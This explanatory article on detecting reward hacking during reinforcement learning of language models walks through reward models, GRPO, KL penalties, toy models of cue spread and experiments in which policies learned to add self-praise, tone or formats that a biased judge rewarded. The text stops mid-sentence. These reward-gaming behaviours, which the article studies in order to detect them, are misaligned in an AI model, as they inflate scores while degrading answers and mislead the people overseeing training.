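# Detecting during training when a model latches onto a spurious cue in its reward signal

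## How reinforcement learning from an imperfect reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it produce outputs, scoring them, and changing the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful or its solutions to math and programming problems more often correct. The best-known variety is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score estimates which answers people would prefer.

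Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers build a stand-in, a scorer that runs cheaply on any text, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. If the scorer consistently errs in one direction, training tends to push the model in that direction too. The model may learn to write longer answers, add bullet points or praise its own work because these raise the score without improving the answers. A team would want to catch this during training because runs can be long. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a run for the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B that went on for an extra 21 days on 224 graphics processors. If a team discovers a fault only at the end of such a run, it may have to pay for much of the run again.

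### One step of training

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A single training step runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a fixed collection.
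2. The policy samples one or more answers to each prompt. Each sampled answer is a *rollout*.
3. A scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward.
4. An optimizer works out which small change to the weights would make the high-reward rollouts more probable and the low-reward ones less so, and applies it.

The next step starts from the changed policy, so the model always learns from its own current behavior. This repeats for thousands of batches or more, and the program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*.

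As a running example, suppose a company trains an assistant on everyday questions, using a scorer that gives slightly higher marks to long, bulleted answers. One prompt asks how to stop a bicycle chain from squeaking. Nineteen of every twenty rollouts say in two or three sentences to clean, dry and oil the chain. The other gives the same advice as a long bulleted list, padded with headings on tools and safety.

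### Three sources of reward

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) sort existing scorers into reward models, rule-based checks and AI judges. They call the output of all three a *proxy reward* because each approximates a true reward that nobody can compute.

A *reward model* is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ that accounts for their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties preference to the difference in scores:

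$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimizes, over all the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is small when the network scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, and a reward of 3 means little by itself.

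The bicycle example shows how a bias can enter without a coding mistake. Suppose annotators see many pairs with equally good advice and pick the long bulleted version 55% of the time because it looks more thorough at a glance. The score difference that best fits those choices is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The reward model therefore adds about 0.2 points for the format, which accurately reflects what annotators choose. Real scorers have similar preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that widely used preference models, including GPT-4 and human evaluators, favor lists, links, bold text and emojis. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the reward gained in RLHF to length.

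A *verifiable check* is a program that compares a final answer with a known one or runs a piece of code against tests. Bullet points don't raise its score, but it can still reward the wrong thing. The program has to find the answer before it can check it, so such rewards typically require a set format, such as a box around the result. Ackermann and colleagues note that these rewards often include a separate term for correct formatting, so a wrong answer in the right format earns part of the reward. A check on the final answer also gives full reward to a lucky guess with an invented derivation above it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) centers its account of verifiable rewards on this weakness.

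An *AI judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to grade outputs against written criteria. Judges can score essays or medical advice, which no program could check, but they have their own biases. The judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reproduces, includes an instruction to ignore the length of the answers, so its designers evidently expected length to bias the grades. An answer may also get a better grade by claiming to meet the criteria completely. Giving a judge the correct answer doesn't always keep a model from exploiting it. In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model trained on school mathematics learned to exploit such a judge, and its true performance collapsed.

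### Proxy and gold, cue and shortcut

The measure of what the developers really wanted is the *gold reward*. For the bicycle question it would be something like the quality of the advice to a person holding an oil can. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum, and the same decomposition serves for the other scorers:

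$$r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) = r_{\text{gold}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $B$ is the scorer's bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In the example, $B$ is 0.2 for a long bulleted answer and zero for any other. A gap between proxy and gold does harm when it changes the order of the answers, which it can't do if it is the same for every answer. If the short answer about the chain is better by 0.1 on the gold scale, the bulleted one still scores 0.1 higher on the proxy, and the optimizer uses only the proxy.

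A *cue* is a feature of an output that raises the reward without making the output better. Many cues can be counted. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that mark bold text. But whether a feature is a cue depends on the prompt. A packing list should have bullets, and an answer is sometimes longer because it contains more information.

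A policy has a *shortcut* when it has learned to produce the cue because doing so increased its reward. The twentieth rollout at step 0 contains the cue, but there is no shortcut yet because reinforcement learning hasn't started. At step 600, the policy may write the same answer word for word as part of a shortcut. Telling the two cases apart therefore takes more than one rollout: we need to know whether the cue has become more frequent and whether reward caused the increase.

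In *reward hacking*, the policy gains proxy reward through a shortcut, so the average of $B$ rises while the average gold reward $r_{\text{gold}}$ stalls or falls. A policy can also learn a shortcut while it is improving. If the assistant learns to give better advice and to put everything in bullets during the same hundred steps, both changes raise the proxy reward, and we cannot tell from the total how much of the gain came from each.

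### The update

The optimizer in step 4 follows a *policy gradient*, the direction in weight space that raises the expected reward. To find it, the program needs to know whether a given rollout was good relative to what the policy normally does, and so it needs a baseline to compare with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, gets the baseline cheaply by sampling a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and using their average reward. Leaving out some refinements, the update is

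$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes answers with above-average reward for their group more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to how far each reward is from the average. The quantity $\hat{A}_i$ is the *advantage*. The full method also clips the change in each token's probability, so that several updates on the same batch cannot move the policy too far.

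Suppose four rollouts on the bicycle chain give equally good advice, but the three plain ones each earn a reward of 1.0 and the bulleted one earns 1.2. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so each plain answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and the bulleted one gets +1.73. A bonus of 0.02 instead of 0.2 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the bonus's size. Some later variants omit the division. In a real group the answers would also differ in quality, and those differences would often outweigh a bonus of this size. But they favor bullets in some groups and plain text in others, while the bonus always favors bullets. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, so even an uncommon format has a fair chance of appearing in a group.

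The update does not identify which features of an answer earned the reward. When the scorer gives one number for the whole answer, every token receives the same advantage, so the instruction to wipe the chain with a rag is rewarded or penalized as much as the bullet point marker in front of it. The features that go with high scores become apparent only over many groups of answers.

### The KL penalty

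Reward models learn from comparisons between answers that some earlier policy wrote, and their scores become less reliable as the new policy drifts away from that material. The traditional safeguard is to charge the policy for drifting. The training objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

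where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The *KL divergence*, in nats, is the average amount by which the policy assigns its own answers a higher log-probability than the reference does. It is zero when the two behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price.

The penalty limits a shortcut without ruling it out. Lambert derives the policy that would maximize this objective exactly:

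$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With a bonus of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.04$, the KL coefficient used in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds of a long bulleted answer rise by a factor of $e^{5}$, about 148. A format that began in 5% of rollouts would end up in about 89% of them, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original model. With $\beta = 0.2$ it would reach about 12%. These figures assume an ideal optimizer. Real runs stop short of them, and GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, but the calculation shows that a model can learn a shortcut of this kind with little departure from the original model.

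Practitioners differ on whether to use the penalty. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations include it as of 2026. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it slows training and may not improve the result, and that recent projects have dropped it for rule-based rewards. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source implementation, lists a default $\beta$ of zero.

### What a training team can see

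The table lists the main kinds of information a training run produces and what we might expect of each, based on the mechanism alone, as the assistant learns to write long bulleted answers.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | What the bulleted-list shortcut might do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | The scorer, at every step | Raise it, as better advice also would |
| Loss | The optimizer's objective | Possibly very little |
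| KL divergence | Token probabilities under the policy and the reference | Raise it, as any change of habit would |
| Gradients | The computation behind each weight update | Add a steady push toward bullets |
| Activations | The numbers inside the network as it processes text | Shift them, if the network represents the format internally |
| Rollouts | The sampled text, with its length and other statistics | Make lists longer and more common |

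The logged loss need not fall as the policy improves, unlike the loss in other kinds of machine learning. In the original form of GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero, so if the program makes a single update per batch, the reported loss is just $\beta$ times the KL estimate, however fast the policy is learning. The KL divergence may also be missing from the log, because Hugging Face's software records it only when $\beta$ is above zero.

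Teams usually cannot observe the gold reward or whether each rollout uses the shortcut. They occasionally estimate the gold reward by running benchmarks or human ratings on a checkpoint, but the estimates are noisy. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 project, repeated runs of the same model on the science test GPQA varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, enough to hide a small decline. A few lines of code could label the rollouts that use bullets, but only if somebody already suspects bullets. An AI judge may have several biases that are hard to separate. Wang, Hao and colleagues observe that in ordinary runs nobody knows when the hacking began, so researchers have no known onset to test an alarm against.

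Detecting a shortcut during training requires knowing which logged quantities change when a policy learns it, and when. Suppose long bulleted answers make up 5% of rollouts at the start and 90% by step 600. A signal that moved at step 50, while the format was still rare, would leave time to repair the reward model. One that moved at step 300 would reveal the shortcut as it spread, with some of the damage already done. One that moved only after step 600 would add little to what anyone could learn by reading ten rollouts. A signal would be useless at any step if it moved just as readily when the assistant was learning to give better advice.

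## How a rare cue takes over a policy, and when it counts as learned

A cue can stay in one or two percent of a policy's answers for hundreds of training steps and then spread to most of them within a few dozen more. A model with only two kinds of answer reproduces this pattern and roughly indicates how much warning a team could hope for.

### A model with two behaviors

Suppose an AI judge adds a bonus $b$ of 0.5 to any answer that ends by praising itself, for instance with "This covers everything you need to know." Before training, 1% of the assistant's rollouts end this way. Assume for now that the praise has nothing to do with how good the rest of the answer is, and that a single number $z$ inside the policy sets how often it appears:

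$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The *prevalence* $p$ of the cue is the share of rollouts that contain it, and $z$ is the *logit*, or log-odds, of $p$. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 and $z$ is about −4.6. At 50%, the odds are even and $z$ is zero.

The bonus adds $bp$ to the average reward, so the gradient on the cue's logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = b\,p(1-p)$$

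This gradient peaks at a prevalence of 50%, and at 1% it has only 4% of its peak strength. The optimizer learns by comparing answers that have the cue with answers that lack it, and at first few groups contain both. With eight rollouts per prompt, only about 8% of groups contain any self-praise when the prevalence is 1%. At 50%, over 99% of groups contain both kinds of answer. Above 50%, the gradient weakens again because answers without the cue become rare.

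The bonus also spreads the rewards out. If the quality of the answers varies with variance $\sigma_q^2$, independently of the cue, then

$$\text{Var}(r) = \sigma_q^2 + b^2\,p(1-p)$$

With $b = 0.5$, the extra term is about 0.0025 when 1% of answers have the cue and 0.0625 when 50% do. A team monitoring either the push on the cue or the added variance would therefore get its clearest signal when half the answers already had the cue.

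How fast the cue spreads depends on how the optimizer uses the gradient. Plain gradient ascent moves $z$ in proportion to the gradient, so a rare cue grows slowly. A *natural gradient* method instead measures the size of an update by how much the policy's behavior changes, which in this model cancels the factor $p(1-p)$. With a learning rate $\eta$, we get

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta b, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \eta b\,p(1-p)$$

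The second formula is the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to model how an advantageous trait spreads through a population. Under it, the log-odds of the cue rise linearly, so its prevalence follows an S-shaped curve. The table compares the two rules for a cue that starts at 1% prevalence, with times shown as a percentage of the time the cue takes to reach 50%.

| Prevalence | Gradient, relative to its peak | Time elapsed, natural gradient | Time elapsed, plain gradient |
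|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 19% | 36% | 77% |
| 10% | 36% | 52% | 88% |
| 25% | 75% | 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the natural gradient, a cue takes about half as long to go from 1% to 10% of rollouts as it does to go from 1% to 50%. Someone reading ten random rollouts would have about a 10% chance of seeing the cue at the start, and about a 65% chance once it reaches 10%. Under plain gradient ascent, the cue stays rare for much longer and then rises steeply. Adding GRPO's division by the standard deviation to plain ascent gives a result between the two, because the division amplifies the weak early signal. With large groups, and the bonus as the only source of differences in reward, the cue would reach 10% after 73% of the time it takes to go from 1% to 50%.

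The starting prevalence also matters more under plain ascent than under the natural gradient. If the cue starts at 0.5% instead of 1%, the time it takes to reach 50% nearly doubles under plain ascent but grows by only about 15% under the natural gradient. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, which explores how a model's starting probabilities shape its later training, describes dynamics in which an early advantage compounds as "rich-get-richer".

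A KL penalty limits how far the cue can spread. By Lambert's formula for the optimal policy, the odds of the cue can grow by a factor of at most $e^{b/\beta}$, where $b$ is the cue's reward bonus and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. For a cue that starts at 1% prevalence with a bonus of 0.5, the final prevalence is about 60% with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 11% with $\beta = 0.2$. The cue approaches this limit gradually because, under the natural gradient, the push on its log-odds $z$ is $b - \beta(z - z_0)$, which shrinks steadily as $z$ rises above its starting value $z_0$.

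The model above is illustrative. A language model has billions of weights that affect many habits at once, rather than a single number that controls self-praise, and it may have to learn a cue in pieces. Experiments can still test the predictions that a cue's starting prevalence matters a great deal and that a larger bonus makes the cue spread faster.

### Traits that spread without earning anything

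In practice, a cue is usually correlated with quality. Suppose that answers with the cue would score $\delta$ higher on average even without the bonus, perhaps because the policy praises its answers more often when they are good. The log-odds then rise at the rate $\eta(b + \delta)$. If $\delta$ is positive, the cue will spread even when the scorer gives no bonus for it ($b = 0$).

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a general version of this effect. Their formula is the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average value across the generations of a population:

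$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The score $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and $T$ is the average score over the policy's answers. The weight $\omega$ is an answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The first term captures the changing mix of answers. The second captures any change in the score of a given answer. It is zero for traits that we can read off the text, such as self-praise, because the same text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it. For a cue that is either present or absent, the first term equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average $\omega$ between answers with and without the cue. The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears in the two-behavior model.

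Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that the reward ignored, and separately varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the reward function stayed the same. A trait that no answer had couldn't spread, however useful it might have been.

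They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned somebody's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct option. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Copying was probably more reliable than the model's own arithmetic, at least at first, so the reward favored copying even though nobody had designed it to. The Price equation, applied to the shifting probabilities, predicted changes that closely matched those the researchers measured directly.

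A feature can become more common during training even if the scorer doesn't reward the feature itself. For example, answers may be getting longer because the longer ones happen to be the ones with correct derivations. To check whether the scorer rewards the feature itself, a team could score the same answer with and without it, which measures $b$ directly.

The range of training tasks may also affect which habits dominate. Self-praise that impresses one judge earns a bonus only on that judge's tasks, whereas a habit of working out what the grader wants could earn reward on all of them. In the toy model in the post *Physics of RL*, the rarer this reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Reward-seeking would also be harder than self-praise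 to catch by counting phrases, because it could produce different text on every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it across several reinforcement learning pipelines.

### Planting a known bias in a judge

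To test the two-behavior picture against real training runs, we need to know what the cue is and how much it pays. Wang and colleagues, whose decomposition of the proxy reward appeared earlier, built an environment that provides both. They call it CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, where a *rubric* is a list of written grading criteria. It uses two AI judges. One grades each answer against the rubric, and the other only checks whether the answer contains a chosen cue. The policy trains on the combination:

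$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,c, \qquad c \in \{0, 1\}$$

The second judge sets $c$ to 1 when it finds the cue, and $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the main experiments, corresponds to the bonus $b$. The clean score is only a stand-in for the gold reward, because the first judge presumably has its own biases. But the researchers know exactly how much of each reward came from the bias they planted.

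They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. On each, they did a separate run for each of four cues: particular words or phrases (a *lexical* cue), a warm or blessing tone, self-praise, and a rigid output format, which on VerInstruct meant a three-part structure. The policy learned the shortcut in six of the eight runs.

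The shortcuts hurt the model's medical performance, though not always enough to cancel the benefits of training. The model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench benchmark before training and 47.4 after ordinary training without a planted cue. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score to 36.1. With the lexical and tone bonuses, the model still improved, but by less, to 44.4 and 43.2. A team that checked only whether the score was rising would have missed those two shortcuts.

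To date the start of the hacking, Wang and colleagues combine two measurements. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the proxy and clean scores over the $N_t$ rollouts at step $t$:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(r_{\text{proxy}}(t,i) - r_{\text{clean}}(t,i)\big)$$

Since the scores differ only by the bonus, $G(t)$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of rollouts in which the second judge found the cue. The other measurement, $M(t)$, is the percentage of high-scoring rollouts (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) in which text-matching rules detect the shortcut. An answer with the cue can reach that threshold with a clean score of 0.49, while one without it has to be nearly perfect, so $M(t)$ will tend to exceed the shortcut's prevalence among all rollouts.

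Wang and colleagues average both curves over five-step windows, then find the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. They use three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the high-scoring answers (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), so the 12 pairs can give up to 12 different steps. They take the most common step as the onset, choosing the earlier one in a tie. They also report the full range, which shows how much the onset depends on the thresholds.

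| Tasks | Cue | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio of cue and task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

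In every run, the chosen onset is the first or second step of the range, so it marks an early point in the takeover.

### Why some shortcuts start so late

The bonus was the same in all six runs, but onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to how compatible each cue is with good work. They measured this over the first 60 steps with an *odds ratio*, dividing the odds that a successful answer contains the cue by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value above 1 means the cue and success tend to occur together. A warm closing line is about equally common in successful and unsuccessful medical answers, with a ratio of 1.02. Self-praise is more common in unsuccessful answers, with ratios of 0.57 and 0.53, and its onset came last on both sets of tasks.

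Within each set of tasks, the order of the onsets matches the order of the odds ratios. But each set has only three runs, and the two lowest ratios belong to self-praise, which might be slow for some other reason. The measuring window also ends only eight steps before the earliest onset, so the tone shortcut was probably already spreading while the researchers measured its ratio.

Under the two-behavior model, the odds ratio seems too weak to account for most of the delay. Suppose half of the answers without self-praise succeed. With an odds ratio of 0.57, about 36% of the answers with self-praise would succeed. If the average clean score is lower by the same 0.14, the net reward for self-praise is still 0.36 per answer instead of 0.5. That should delay the onset by about 40%, but on HealthBench self-praise took nearly seven times as many steps as tone.

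Rarity could account for the difference. People often end medical advice with a kind word, and a language model trained on their writing will do so too, but few medical answers end by announcing how complete they are. A cue that suits the task is likely to start out more common and to have a higher odds ratio. Soubki and colleagues separated these two factors in their small simulation, but the CHERRL comparison doesn't.

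The self-praise run on HealthBench also lets us compare the two update rules. Moving from the loosest thresholds to the strictest delayed its onset by only six steps, so the shortcut was growing very fast by then, for example from 16% of rollouts to 24% in six steps. If the log-odds had always climbed at that pace, the cue would have taken about 35 steps to get from 1% to 16%. Onset came at step 460, so the same constant pace would imply a starting prevalence of roughly one answer in $10^{17}$. Plain gradient ascent fits the same growth rate and onset step with a starting prevalence of about 0.4%. This is a rough fit to a single run, and the policy may have needed to learn something else first, but it favors a long period at low prevalence followed by a sudden rise. That pattern makes it harder to design an alarm, because the cue is too rare to see for most of the time before onset.

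Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity also explains why no hacking appeared in two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, because the policy would have needed many more steps to discover these cues. Under plain gradient ascent, a cue that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long, which could easily exceed the length of a run. Longer runs might therefore have shown hacking.

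After its onset, the format shortcut on VerInstruct spread more slowly than the shortcuts in the other five runs. Its incidence took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, while theirs rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. Wang and colleagues suspected that Qwen3-4B had trouble writing the structure, so they asked it directly for each cue 300 times. It produced the lexical cue every time, the tone 98.67% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format requires the model to organize its whole answer into three parts, whereas it can add a stock phrase in one place.

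The format run also contradicts the two-behavior model. Wang and colleagues repeated it with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0, and going from 20% to 30% still took about 140 steps. According to the model, the largest bonus should have worked more than three times as fast as the smallest. GRPO's rescaling would reduce that difference but not remove it. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the largest bonus should still have worked about twice as fast. A single logit may describe the spread of a stock phrase reasonably well, but it evidently leaves out whatever limited how fast the format spread.

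### When a shortcut counts as learned

A shortcut that spreads gradually has no natural starting point, so researchers must choose one, and their choice determines whether an alarm counts as early or late. CHERRL's joint thresholds are the most elaborate of the three definitions in use. PRIME and SimHack, two methods for forecasting shortcuts, use simpler rules based on prevalence. PRIME requires a hack rate of 25% at two successive evaluations, and SimHack uses the point when half of all rollouts show the shortcut.

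CHERRL's definition requires a clean score, which an ordinary run doesn't have. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, its gap thresholds are reached when the cue appears in 16%, 20% or 24% of rollouts, so it usually gives the earliest date of the three definitions. The second threshold checks that the cue appears among the answers that training rewards most. Each five-step average includes two later steps, which is fine for labeling a finished run but would delay a live alarm.

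Wang and colleagues also checked whether people could recognize the shortcuts consistently. Five of them rated 120 answers from before, around and after the shortcut's onset in four runs, marking each shortcut as absent, weak or dominant without knowing which step an answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and their ratings differed by only one level on 34 of the other 35. People can evidently tell whether an answer shows a shortcut, but this doesn't determine how many such answers a policy has to write before it counts as having learned one.

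The 25% rule requires a second evaluation because small samples are noisy. If the true hack rate is 18% and each evaluation uses 100 rollouts, about one evaluation in twenty will show 25% or more by chance. Two in a row will do so about once in 400 tries. However, the second evaluation makes the date depend on how often the team evaluates. The half-of-rollouts rule is simple, but by the time it is met, half of the answers use the shortcut. In the two-behavior model, prevalence rises fastest at that point, so a small error in measuring it moves the date very little.

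For example, suppose a cue starts at a prevalence of 1%, its log-odds rise by 0.01 per step, and it earns a bonus of 0.5. An alarm sounds at step 320, when the cue appears in 20% of rollouts. Under the 25% rule, evaluations run every 20 steps, and the cue counts as learned at the second of the two successful evaluations. For CHERRL's rule, assume that the cue is common enough among the high-scoring answers that only the reward gap matters.

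| Definition | Onset (step) | Prevalence at onset | Lead time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERRL's joint thresholds | 294 | 16% | −26 steps |
| 25% at two successive evaluations | 380 | 31% | 60 steps |
| Half of all rollouts | 460 | 50% | 140 steps |

The same alarm is 26 steps late by CHERRL's definition and 140 steps early by the half-of-rollouts rule. When Wang and colleagues graded an AI agent that searches training logs for shortcuts, they reduced this problem by reporting how far its estimate was from the whole range of dates as well as from the single onset. On this trajectory the range would run from step 294 to step 345, and the alarm would fall inside it.

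Definitions of onset disagree more when a shortcut spreads slowly. In the HealthBench lexical run, the choice of thresholds moved the onset by only four steps. In the VerInstruct format run, an alarm at step 350 would come 49 steps after the earliest onset and 93 steps before the latest. A detector could therefore seem to give more warning than another only because its designers tested it on a slower shortcut or used a later definition of onset. Reporting the prevalence at the moment of the alarm as well would help, because an alarm when 3% of answers have the cue means much the same thing in a fast run as in a slow one.

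A strong KL penalty can stop a cue from spreading before the run meets any of the three definitions of onset. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the self-praise in our example levels off at 11% of answers. The reward gap stops at about 0.055, below CHERRL's lowest threshold, and the prevalence stays well below 25%. Reward has still made the cue eleven times more common, but if a detector correctly flagged that change, the detection would be counted as a false alarm.

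## Catching shortcuts while a classifier or reward model is trained

The idea of catching a shortcut while a model is learning it developed in research on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs to be sorted into waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, so a network can score well by using the background and ignoring the bird. The cue here is a feature of the input that goes along with the correct label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the network should judge. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise reserves the word *shortcut* for a model's reliance on such a cue.

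Shortcuts are easier to detect in this kind of supervised training than in training a policy. The examples and their labels are fixed before training starts, so if 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, the network encounters that pattern on every pass through the data. A policy has to happen to produce a rare line of self-praise before it can learn that the line is rewarded. Researchers can also follow a single photograph through supervised training and see when the network classifies it correctly.

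Networks trained by gradient descent also usually learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. A patch of blue, for example, is simpler than the shape of a bill. According to the survey, a spurious cue with little noise can also predict the labels better than a relevant feature that varies a lot from image to image. But models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier than the real task.

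A reward model learns like a classifier. Its Bradley–Terry loss is an ordinary two-class loss, with the annotators' choices as the fixed labels. A check that works on classifiers might therefore find a bias toward bullet points before reinforcement learning starts, when fixing it means retraining the reward model instead of repeating part of a policy run.

### The layer at which a prediction settles

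An image network works in layers. The early ones tend to pick out simple patterns such as edges and patches, and the later ones combine them. *Prediction depth*, which Baldock and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the number of layers a network needs before its answer for a given example stops changing. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used it to look for shortcuts. The calculation goes like this:

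1. Run a sample of training images through the network and store the activations at every layer.
2. Run the image of interest through the network. At each layer, find the stored images with the most similar activations and let their labels vote on the class.
3. Record the earliest layer after which the vote never changes.

In symbols, with $f^k_{\text{knn}}(x)$ for the vote at layer $k$,

$$PD(x) = \min\{k : f^k_{\text{knn}}(x) = f^i_{\text{knn}}(x) \text{ for all } i > k\}$$

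The depth is undefined when the vote is close to a tie, as often happens early in training. A histogram of depths over many images shows how many predictions settle in the network's first few layers.

Murali and colleagues expected a cue to do harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the *core feature*, the feature that should decide the label. They tested this by stacking two small images into one, with the cue in the top half and the core feature in the bottom half. During training, each half predicted the label perfectly. They then blanked out the top half to see what the network had learned about the bottom half. The numbers in parentheses are mean prediction depths for each kind of image.

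| Cue (top half) | Core feature (bottom half) | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.9% | 50.8% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 99.9% | 50.5% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.9% | 68.8% |

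The network ignored the cue when it was harder than the core feature, but when the cue was easier, accuracy without it usually fell to chance. The last row averages four runs that differed widely. Accuracy with the cue present was at least 98.9% in all six cases, so a team tracking only that number would have counted them all as successes.

A more realistic test trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so many of the patients who have it also have a tube in the picture. After one pass through the data, the depth histogram had peaks at layers 4 and 40, and both barely changed during the rest of training. Heat maps of the image regions that mattered to those layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks, a problem that the usual accuracy curves did not show. The chance that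 the network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one was 94% for patients with a drain and 74% for those without.

This detects shortcuts early, but a person still has to decide whether a peak is suspicious. Plain handwritten digits have a mean prediction depth of 2.2 even without a spurious cue, because they are easy to classify. Murali and colleagues could treat a peak at layer 4 as a warning because radiologists find collapsed lungs hard to spot. It's much less clear at what depth a reward model should settle on the better of two answers about a bicycle chain.

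### Sorting examples by the network's early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out how fast a cue gains influence. Early in training, a network with one hidden layer behaves almost like a linear model, and the influence of each feature on its output grows steadily. Leaving out small error terms, their result gives the ratio

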